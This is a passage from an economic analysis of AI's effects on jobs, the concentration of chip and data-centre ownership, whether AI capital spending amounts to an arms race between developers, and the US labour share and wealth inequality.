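The study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the workforce. Total employment in its sample rose by 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The layoff trap requires a large drop in what workers can spend, and slower hiring of people in their early twenties is unlikely to cause one.

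### Layoffs and building sites

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announcements that named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and vacated jobs that companies don't refill. It may also include layoffs that companies blamed on AI because that looked better than admitting to falling sales. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

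The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. It's hard to believe that AI replaced thirty times as many people in May as in October. A few large announcements, or a change in how companies explain layoffs, could account for much of the difference.

Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the normal trend. Subtracting this from the number of announced layoffs would be misleading, because it is an estimate relative to a trend rather than a count, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. Still, some of companies' AI spending clearly becomes wages, which the layoff-trap model leaves out. Few of the graphic designers and customer-service staff whose jobs Goldman considers at risk will earn those wages.

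In the latest figures, for November 2026, American payrolls fell by 6,000. Forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, and the government also lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Specialist contractors for commercial buildings, who include those building data centres, added 8,800 jobs. It is hard to tell the cause from one bad month, and market and economic conditions have overtaken AI as the reason companies most often give for cutting jobs in 2026.

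In October, Goldman forecast that AI would displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Its economists expect little change in 2027 and a greater impact in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

### Do firms automate because their rivals do?

None of this evidence shows that they do. The payroll study groups workers by occupation and age, and the layoff counts are totals of announcements from the whole economy. Neither compares a firm's decisions with those of its competitors.

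Some figures are consistent with an arms race. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. Firms may have adopted it faster because their rivals were doing so, but AI also improved quickly and may have become more useful than they expected. Goldman finds weaker job growth in industries that use more AI, but this would be true with or without rivalry.

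Waves of layoffs would also be poor evidence of an arms race. Goldman's research suggests that firms have historically waited for recessions to make automation layoffs. If ten banks cut staff in the same month, they may all be reacting to the same downturn rather than to each other.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries where many firms are replacing staff, such as customer support and software services. A technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits, so a fall would be a useful clue. But ordinary price competition can also pass the savings on to customers, and recessions lower profits too. The researchers concede that displacement is not yet widespread enough for the effect to be visible, and describe their result as a warning about a weakness in the economy.

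A better test would use a tool that only some firms can buy. Suppose an AI agent for handling insurance claims at first works with only one brand of office software. Insurers that use another brand have to wait, for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Researchers could then check whether the waiting insurers spend more on other AI tools where they compete with insurers that have the agent. Spending is a better measure than layoffs because an insurer that loses customers may cut staff without automating anything.

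If the waiting insurers spent more, that would be evidence that they react to rivals. If they didn't, firms could still be automating too much, because in the basic layoff-trap model each firm does so whatever the others do.

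## The companies that own the chips and data centres

An insurer that replaces claims staff with an AI agent pays for computing power instead of wages. Part of that payment goes to the company that trained the model, and much of the rest goes to whoever owns the chips it runs on. In the warning about learning agents, computing power is one of the new means of production, so it matters who owns it and why they are buying so much more.

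### Owners and tenants

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short reports by the research group Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, mostly because newer chips are better at running them.

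Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google has about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together have just over 5 percent. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, but smuggling is probably too small to change the overall distribution much.

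The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta use many of their own chips to select advertisements and posts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | Plausible range |
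|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The best estimates of the five companies' compute have a Gini coefficient of only 0.19, so the five are fairly equal. The gap between them and everyone else is far wider than the gaps among them. In the contest between two firms, spending was highest when the firms were equal, so if there is a race for compute anywhere, it should be among these five.

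The spending is certainly large enough for an arms race. Capital spending by the biggest cloud and internet companies rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year.

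Anthropic's accounts show the same growth at a company that rents computing capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a securities filing that the company's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion of that on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on the same things. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can only afford it if it keeps growing.

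### Why so few companies

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. The main reason given is that a model costs a great deal to train and much less to run.

Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50. A company with a billion customers then spends $60 per customer. One with 100 million customers spends $150 per customer and can't match the larger company's price without losing money. If five companies each trained a model and served 200 million customers, together they would spend $100 billion a year, while a single company could serve the same people for $60 billion.

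Vipra and Korinek add that data, chips and skilled staff are scarce, and that the first company to enter the market has an advantage. One company can also train models for several uses more cheaply than separate companies can. User data may strengthen the leader further if more customers produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more customers. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a market with several competitors becomes a monopoly once this feedback is strong enough, but the simulation doesn't show how strong the feedback is in reality.

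The argument about training costs has weakened since 2023 because agents that work on a task for hours are expensive to run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, a larger share than in 2024. If serving a customer cost $500 instead of $50, the large company in the example would have costs of $510 per customer and the small one $600. The small company's costs would then be 18 percent higher than its rival's instead of 150 percent higher, which would make it much easier for the small company to survive.

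But larger companies also pay less for compute. Anthropic says in its filing that compute bought under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. A start-up that can't commit to years of payments has to buy at the short-term price. It is in the same position as firm B in the contest, which paid 2 per unit when firm A paid 1.

So far no monopoly has emerged. In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader. By the end of 2025, its lead in compute over Google DeepMind was too small to be certain, and three other developers had at least a third as much compute as OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek did allow that a few companies might lead instead of one. Investors' money may also have kept more companies in business than the market can support. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those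 that followed railway booms could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals.

The five owners' 71 percent share doesn't by itself mean that they can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers. The bottleneck may also be one step further up that chain, at Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 percent of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

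### Is the spending a race?

The case for seeing this spending as ordinary investment is that customers are waiting for more capacity. In October 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown by 48 percent in a year, and Google's had more than doubled. A company in this position would want more chips even if it had no rivals.

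However, some of those customers may be racing each other. Most of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments will become sales for other companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic each rent more compute for fear of falling behind, the cloud companies see strong demand and build more data centres. In the example about traders, the telecoms company also had five willing customers for its faster line, and renting it left all five worse off.

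Developers use compute to answer customers' questions and to research and train models. Customers pay for the answers, and developers would want most of the compute that produces them even if they decided together. But when five companies each train a similar model, they pay for the same thing five times, and this duplication accounts for the $40 billion difference in the example above. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two uses in 2025, so a large part of its budget could be spending on a race, though not all of the research will be duplication.

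The duplication also benefits customers, and the developers' joint profit doesn't include that benefit. Price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, money that customers kept. Nolan thinks pressure from competitors may be the reason. A single company that trained one model for everyone would waste less, but it could also charge more.

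#### Watching what rivals do

Another test is whether companies spend more when their rivals do. Between January and July 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all raised their spending plans for the year, and Microsoft's plan was well above Fitzgerald's January estimate. They may have been reacting to each other, but strong demand for AI would have had the same effect on all four.

A better test would use an event that directly affects only one company's spending. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, while Meta raised only the bottom of its range. This looks like evidence against a race, since none of these rivals cut its own plan when Microsoft fell behind.

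The lack of a visible reaction to Microsoft's $5 billion change is very weak evidence against an arms race, because equal firms hardly react to small changes even in a pure contest. When B spends *b* competing for a prize of 100, A's most profitable spending is 10√*b* − *b*. If B cuts its spending from 25 to 20, A's most profitable spending falls only from 25 to 24.7. A would cut back to about 17 only if B dropped to 5. Microsoft's change was less than 3 percent of its plan, too little to provoke a visible reaction.

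A serious fault in a new Nvidia chip would be a better test of why Google buys computing capacity. The fault would hurt Google less than its rivals, because nearly four fifths of its compute comes from chips of its own design. If Google then slowed its purchases while its customers' demand held up, that would suggest it had been buying partly to keep up with them.

#### Paying to be early

The companies might agree on how much to build but disagree on how fast. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that’s not the world that we live in". In Gan's model, three AI companies also move faster when they race than they would if they decided together.

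Building fast is expensive. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to short-term compute, which it bought instead of waiting for cheaper capacity. A company might pay that premium to avoid losing customers to a rival while it waits, but it might also do so to profit from serving them sooner.

The spending has also reduced the owners' free cash flow, which is the money a company has left after running its business and paying for equipment. For the four companies together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. An arms race would reduce free cash flow, but so does any large investment in its first years. Google expects its servers to last six years and its buildings seven to 40, so most of the revenue from them is still to come. Meta says its AI agent,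 Muse, will become profitable once it costs less than a tenth as much to run and has enough paying business. The company expects to get the running cost that low within a year.

The spending is probably part race and part investment. A race is most plausible where developers train similar models and pay extra to have them early. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the spending is due to racing, but this will be clearer if prices and profits both collapse once the data centres are full of chips.

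### When compute gets cheaper

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how the price of compute changes a race between developers. In the model, each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the companies' total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every company also suffers a loss.

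In their examples, performance rises with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the compute to double its performance. Without the risk of disaster, this makes the earlier contest between A and B much milder. For a prize of 100, two equal firms spend 12.5 each instead of 25, because additional compute gains them less. If B pays twice as much per unit as A, A still buys twice as much compute as B but performs only 1.41 times as well. A wins 59 percent of the time, and expected profits are 46.4 for A and 29.3 for B, compared with 44.4 and 11.1 in the original contest.

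It isn't clear which version of the contest better describes AI companies. Jensen and colleagues cite Jones's experiments with the board game Hex to support their assumption about performance, but the win rates in Hex were closer to those in the harsher contest. A market may be less harsh than Hex, since customers can be content with the second-best model.

#### Safety and the price of chips

The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

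*s* = *A* × *X*^α / *p*^θ,

where *X* is the compute it spends on safety, *p* is its performance, and *A* is a constant. The exponent α says how quickly safety improves with compute, and θ says how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose α = 1/2, θ = 2, and a company has 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or a 90 percent chance. Compute becomes cheaper, and the company doubles its spending on both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by √2, but performance also rises by a factor of √2, which divides the odds by 2. The odds fall to 6.4 to 1, or 86 percent. With θ = 1/2, the same spending would raise the chance to 91 or 92 percent.

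Jensen and colleagues find that, for two equal companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β, where β is the exponent for performance (1/2 in this example). A tax on chips would then make the race safer, but it would do harm if θ were smaller.

The results are stranger when only one company gets a discount. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one reduces the risk almost to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can spend generously on safety. Cloud companies already offer special terms to some developers, and Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. A cloud company that sets the price of compute therefore has some influence over which developer wins and how likely a disaster is.

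The safest outcome in this model is also the most unequal one, which counts against sharing compute more evenly. But in the model, companies can't enter or leave the race, and compute is their only input. Vipra and Korinek agree that a dominant company may take more account of the risks it creates. They also point out that if the whole economy depends on one AI model, the same fault can appear everywhere at once, a danger the race model leaves out.

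### Last year's ability at a discount

Compute concentrates much less power in the market for models less advanced than the leading ones. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek predicted intense competition in this market, and their prediction has held up well. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $1.20 in two years.

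Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. In October 2026, the best of them at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Cheap closed models compete with the open-weight ones. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis reports that Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's Muse Wonder, which scores 44. Customers still have to pay a lot for the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in the same tests.

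People with little computing power don't need the best model for many purposes. A farmer who wants to identify a crop disease gets the same benefit from a correct answer whether or not a better model exists. If models that can do this become almost free, owning data centres gives nobody an advantage in identifying crop diseases. This is good evidence against the idea that dependence on computing power must leave behind people who have little of it.

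Cheap models help less where people compete. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) put AI agents into markets of three traders and found that an agent's profit rose with its own ability but fell as the average ability of its group rose. If all three traders get a better model, each gains much less than if it had upgraded alone. A trader that keeps last year's model earns less as the others upgrade.

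Bargaining agents have the same problem, and so does a small firm defending its computers. The firm can check its software with an open-weight model and fix every flaw the model finds. But an attacker with a model seven months newer can then look for the remaining flaws, so the seven-month lag matters more to the firm than its model's low price.

Differences in how much compute people can buy can also divide them. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using up the ChatGPT allowance on his $20 monthly plan and sometimes going days without access. For $100 a month, he could have five times as much usage. He worries that once agents manage people's money and argue with officials for them, those who can pay for more compute will get more done.

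Many people already can't afford the $20 plan, which costs more than the weakest businesses in the Kenyan trial earned in a month. Falling prices will let more people afford O'Malley's present plan, perhaps quickly. But he reaches its limit because he keeps finding new uses for it, and richer people will be able to afford the new uses first.

### Dearer phones

Building data centres can also hurt people who never use AI, because data-centre chips and phones both need memory. The market research company IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) reports IDC's forecast that the average smartphone will cost about 29 percent more in 2026. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down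 from 533 million in 2025.

That is a fall of two thirds, and it mainly affects people for whom $200 is a lot of money. Not all of the 353 million missing buyers will go without a phone. Some will pay a little over $200 for one that used to cost a little under it, and others will keep their old phone or buy second-hand. IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by about 14 percent in 2026, much less than shipments of cheap phones. But a phone is the only computer many people have, so the shortage also makes it harder for them to use AI models, even as those models get cheaper.

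The memory shortage works through prices, with data centre companies outbidding phone makers, so it isn't strictly an externality. An economist might call this efficient if the memory produces more value in AI than it would have in phones. The shortage would still widen the gap between people, whether the companies were racing or just investing.

### Compute for everyone else

Small firms can rent compute by the hour instead of owning a data centre. They mostly pay higher prices and wait longer when chips are scarce. They usually want to use a model rather than train one, so the price of a finished model matters more to them than the price of chips.

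Universities can still do useful work with little equipment, as the simulated fishery and the Hex experiments show, but none can train a leading model. The data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. It once held the record for size, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. Outside researchers therefore depend on the companies for access to the systems they most need to check.

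Poorer countries also need power stations to run large data centres. The New Carlisle data centre has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that weak energy infrastructure limits what a country can do with the AI tools it adopts. A country with enough money and a good connection can rent compute abroad, but it then earns none of the income from owning that compute.

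#### Public computing schemes

Several governments have decided to provide compute themselves. In January 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, data and software for $2.6 billion over six years. In March 2024, India approved an AI programme of about $1.25 billion over five years, part of it for chips that start-ups and researchers can rent at a subsidised price. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a handful of very large AI data centres.

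These are small sums by the industry's standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together spend about $2 billion a day in 2026, which equals the six-year American budget every 31 hours. Public machines can't compete with theirs at training the largest models, but a few thousand chips can support many smaller projects, such as a university testing an open-weight model or a hospital training a small one on its own data.

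In *Democratize AI?* (2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society objected to the American plan, arguing that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the large technology companies it was supposed to balance. The pilot, which started in January 2024, relied partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A government can avoid relying on commercial clouds by building its own data centre, but it will probably still buy the chips from Nvidia.

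Publicly owned chips also lose their importance quickly. Suppose a government buys 1 percent of all the AI compute sold in one year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips will equal only 0.16 percent of the compute sold two years later. They can still do as much work as before, which is enough for most research. But to help users who have to keep up with a rival, the government would need to buy more chips each year than it did the year before.

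Vipra and Korinek would rather regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal rights of access. This costs the government far less than buying chips, and it reaches small firms that could never use a supercomputer. The argument for it is strongest if one company ends up with the only first-rate model. While at least five well-equipped developers are still competing, a limit on prices might achieve little that competition doesn't, and it could discourage another company from entering the market. A rule that a developer must sell access to its customers' competitors on the same terms has fewer drawbacks, because it stops an AI company from deciding which insurers or accounting firms succeed, however competitive its own market is.

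## How US income and wealth are divided

The last part of the warning about learning agents is that inequality between people widens. The profits of the companies that own the chips and data centres reach people mostly as dividends and higher share prices. The United States is the best place to look for such a change because it has the most AI investment and good data on income and wealth.

### Two routes to a wider gap

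A shift of income from labour to capital can widen inequality. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to capital, and the richest tenth of people get 35 percent of the labour income and 80 percent of the capital income. Their total is 21 + 32 = 53. If 5 moves from labour to capital and those shares stay the same, they get 19.25 + 36 = 55.25, a gain of 2.25 points. The gain would be the same from any starting split, because each dollar that moves takes 35 cents from their labour income and adds 80 cents to their capital income.

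About 2.25 percent of the $33 trillion US economy is $740 billion a year, or roughly $2,400 for each person in the other 90 percent. If incomes were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.43 to 0.45.

The 35 and 80 percent are only illustrative. The richest tenth actually own nearly 90 percent of company shares, according to Huxiu's *The Bottom 50% Hold Only 2.5% of Wealth* (2026, in Chinese). If all 5 points went to shareholders, the richest tenth would gain about 2.75 points instead of 2.25.

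The other route to higher inequality is a wider gap in pay, which doesn't show up in the labour share. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) thinks that pay gaps drove the rise in American inequality between 1980 and 2000, and that income from assets has mattered more since.

### A record low for labour

In the second quarter of 2026, the labour share was 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Al-Eqtisadiah's *American Workers' Share of Income Falls to Lowest Level since 1947* (2026, in Arabic) gives an average of about 55.6 percent for the current decade. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000. The drop of 11 points since then is approximate because the bureau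 regularly revises its data.

Most of the drop came too early for AI to explain. The bureau's indices of costs and prices imply a labour share of about 54.6 percent in early 2024, so the share had fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000. It fell only slightly faster over the next two years, by about 0.5 points a year, and then fell by 0.8 points in the second quarter of 2026.

That quarter was unusual because the price of what businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7 percent, while their labour costs per unit of output rose just over 1 percent. Pay often lags behind a burst of inflation and catches up later, so the steepest part of the recent fall is weak evidence about AI. The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent,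 so the share would have dropped unless prices fell at least as fast.

Employees' pay and benefits are also at a record low as a share of gross domestic income. They made up 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the share for the whole year is below half, it will be the first time since records began in 1929. This measure covers the whole economy but leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes them by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If a self-employed plumber makes $60 an hour and employees in the sector average $40, the bureau counts only $40 of that as labour income.

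#### What a building boom does to the figures

An investment boom can lower both measures before AI replaces any workers. Suppose a chip company sells chips for $100 billion that cost it $30 billion to make, adding $70 billion to its profit this year. The buyer spreads the $100 billion over the six years it expects the chips to last, so its profit this year falls by only about $17 billion. Together, the two companies report about $53 billion more profit, even if the chips have not yet brought in any revenue for the buyer. Spending on data centres therefore shifts recorded income towards capital for as long as that spending keeps growing, whether or not it is part of an arms race.

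The wear on those chips later has a similar effect, because both measures compare pay with gross income, which includes the money companies need just to replace old equipment. If an economy of $33 trillion pays half to labour and then earns another $200 billion that only covers replacing worn-out chips, the labour share falls from 50 to 49.7 percent without making any owner richer.

Accounting doesn't explain everything, though. Over the year to the second quarter, output per hour of work rose 2.2 percent but hourly pay fell 0.1 percent after inflation, so workers as a group got none of that year's productivity gain.

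### Who owns the wealth

The richest 1 percent of Americans held 32 percent of the country's wealth at the end of 2025, and the poorer half held 2.5 percent, according to Federal Reserve figures that Huxiu cites. The average person in the top group had about 640 times as much as the average person in the poorer half. The top group's share was the highest since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989.

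But a record alone is weak evidence about AI's effect, because wealth was becoming more concentrated long before learning agents spread. An essay from the Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, dates the rise from 1980, though researchers disagree about how large it is. Estimates of the largest fortunes are also unreliable, partly because some of the very rich hide money in tax havens.

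The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) reports mounting evidence that AI is helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. AI probably affects wealth most directly through the stock market. An AI company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, so its owners can become much richer years before the company's AI replaces many workers, and can lose the money again if the profits don't come. Income is therefore a better guide to what AI has already done than wealth, which also reflects what investors think it will do.

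### Pay gaps without any gain for capital

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show that AI could make pay much more unequal even if capital gained nothing. In their basic model all income is pay, so the labour share is always 100 percent. The model has three groups of workers. AI can do the work of the first group, such as translators and clerks. The second group, such as machine-learning engineers, build the AI but could also work elsewhere. The third group, such as teachers, do work that AI cannot do and are not involved in building it.

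A firm can hire a translator or buy AI that does the same work, so a translator can't charge more than the AI costs. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does the translator's wage. Engineers' pay rises because other firms have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Suppose that before AI, replaceable workers receive 40 percent of all income, engineers 20 percent and everyone else 40 percent. AI developers spend half their budget on engineers and half on replaceable workers, who help train and check the AI. Suppose also that AI's productivity doubles between the time firms start using it and the time it has taken over every task it can. The formulas then give the following changes.

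| | Change |
|---|---|
| Total output | +15% |
| Pay of replaceable workers | −43% |
| Pay of engineers | +130% |
| Pay of everyone else | +15% |

The ratio of engineers' pay to replaceable workers' pay is now four times what it was before. During this transition, the ratio depends only on how productive AI is. A translator who retrains as an engineer earns far more but doesn't change the pay gap between the two occupations.

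The model's main omission is the data centre. Real AI needs expensive chips as well as engineers, so the owners of the chips would receive part of the income that goes to engineers in the model. A more realistic version would probably have both a wider pay gap and a lower labour share.

### Do data centres crowd out jobs?

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that AI can hold down wages without replacing anyone. He says spending on data centres displaces investment in factories, offices and other projects that employ far more people per dollar. This reduces demand for labour, so wages grow more slowly or even shrink, though he doesn't expect mass unemployment. He thinks the shift also adds to the political power of the very rich, because a small group owns so much of the capital.

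This argument fits the arms-race warning unusually well, because the harm comes from the total amount that companies spend, whichever of them wins. If companies do part of that spending to outdo each other, the race itself widens the gap between owners and workers.

Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker works with about $700,000 worth of buildings and equipment, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman roughly calculates that this capital will employ ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses.

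#### How one investment displaces another

The interest rate links the two kinds of investment. When nearly everyone has a job and companies want to borrow much more, lenders can charge more. A higher rate discourages builders more than buyers of chips. At 5 percent interest, $100 spent on chips that last five years costs $25 in the first year ($20 of wear and $5 of interest), while $100 spent on a building that lasts 50 years costs $7 ($2 of wear and $5 of interest). If interest rises to 7 percent, the first-year cost goes up by 8 percent for the chips and 29 percent for the building.

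In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman shows that business investment in computers and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too because a lot of money came in from abroad, but he sees no such inflow now.

The comparison with the 1990s is useful, but it doesn't show that AI caused the present decline. Inflation also pushes up interest rates, and companies that need less office space since the pandemic have good reason not to build more. Data centres compete with other builders for electricity and equipment, so some crowding out is very likely, but the amount is hard to establish.

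The estimate of ten million jobs is probably too high. Official statistics on fixed assets include houses, and if Krugman's average of $700,000 does too, it's a poor guide to what data centres displace. A finished house employs almost nobody, and housing is one of the two sectors he thinks AI hurts most. The companies will also spend some of the $10 trillion on replacing chips that wear out before 2032, so there will never be $10 trillion worth of data centres at once.

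The effect on wages could still be noticeable. At $700,000 each, 160 million workers use about $112 trillion of capital. Taking away $10 trillion would reduce that by 9 percent. In a textbook model in which a third of income goes to capital, this would lower wages by about 3 percent, or $1,500 a year for someone who earns $50,000. The calculation leaves out what the data centres produce, which could raise the pay of people whose work AI makes more valuable.

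### If machines could do all the work

Automation could also make existing fortunes grow faster by raising the return on wealth, an effect that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo study in *Uneven Growth* (2022). At a return of 5 percent, $1 million grows to $2.7 million in 20 years if its owner spends none of it. At 6 percent, it grows to $3.2 million. Someone with no savings earns no return in either case. If people respond to the higher return by saving enough to push it back down to 5 percent, more of the benefit goes to workers, because the additional capital makes them more productive.

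In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel consider a future in which machines can do everything people can. Nearly all income would then go to capital, and the families that save most or invest best would own a growing share of it. They favour progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid them by moving it abroad.

Most of the disagreement about this scenario comes down to how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

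capital income / labour income = *c* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where *K*/*L* is the amount of capital per worker and *c* is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income, and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 57 percent. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 14 percent, because machines have become plentiful and the people needed to work with them are scarce.

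Past growth in capital is weak evidence about a future with capable robots, because robots could change σ. But the scenario requires machines to replace people in nearly everything. In Jackson and Kanik's model, pay rises in line with GDP for workers whom AI doesn't replace and who don't build it, however productive AI becomes. If customers want many jobs, such as nursing or teaching, to be done by people, ordinary people could do well in a very automated economy. A heavy tax on capital would be riskier now than in the scenario, because today's workers need buildings and machines to earn their wages.

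### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

The American economy as a whole doesn't yet look transformed. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year, the same as its average since 1947. The 3.6 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 may be the start of faster growth, but growth also jumped to 5.2 percent in one quarter of 2025 and then dropped back. In June 2026 Krugman doubted that AI would hurt workers much, but he has since changed his mind because of the scale of the spending.

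AI could also narrow pay gaps. The economist David Autor has argued that it could let people with less training do work that now requires a doctor or a lawyer, which would raise pay in the middle. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of support staff gives a small example, in which novices gained most from their AI assistant.

Income figures also don't count some of what poorer people gain from AI, such as good legal advice for almost nothing. So labour's share of income can fall while the gap between what richer and poorer people can do narrows. This is most plausible for advice and education, and least plausible for housing, which AI can't copy for free.

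### How to tell whether AI is the cause

Industries differ in how much they use AI, so researchers could check whether the labour share falls most where AI spreads fastest. In the third quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output fell for business as a whole but rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America. This is consistent with AI mainly saving office work, but it is only one quarter, and factories had other reasons for higher costs, such as productivity that hardly grew.

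A better study would compare individual firms, as in the proposed test with insurers that have to wait for an AI agent. It should also distinguish a fall in the labour share within firms from a shift of sales towards firms that always had few staff. Either AI or ordinary competition could cause both changes.

Comparing countries can also help explain a fall in labour's share of income. Many countries use the same AI models as the United States but own few of the companies that make them. If labour's share falls just as fast there in the same industries, the use of AI is the likely cause. If it falls mostly in the United States, the profits of chip and cloud companies are a better explanation.

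None of these comparisons would test Krugman's argument well. Borrowers in a town without data centres pay the same interest rates as borrowers in a town full of them, so comparing the towns would miss most of the crowding out. Researchers would need a sudden change in AI spending across the whole country, such as a drop caused by a chip factory fault that delayed deliveries for a year. If interest rates then fell and builders started more houses, Krugman would have much stronger evidence.

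### Sharing the income from capital

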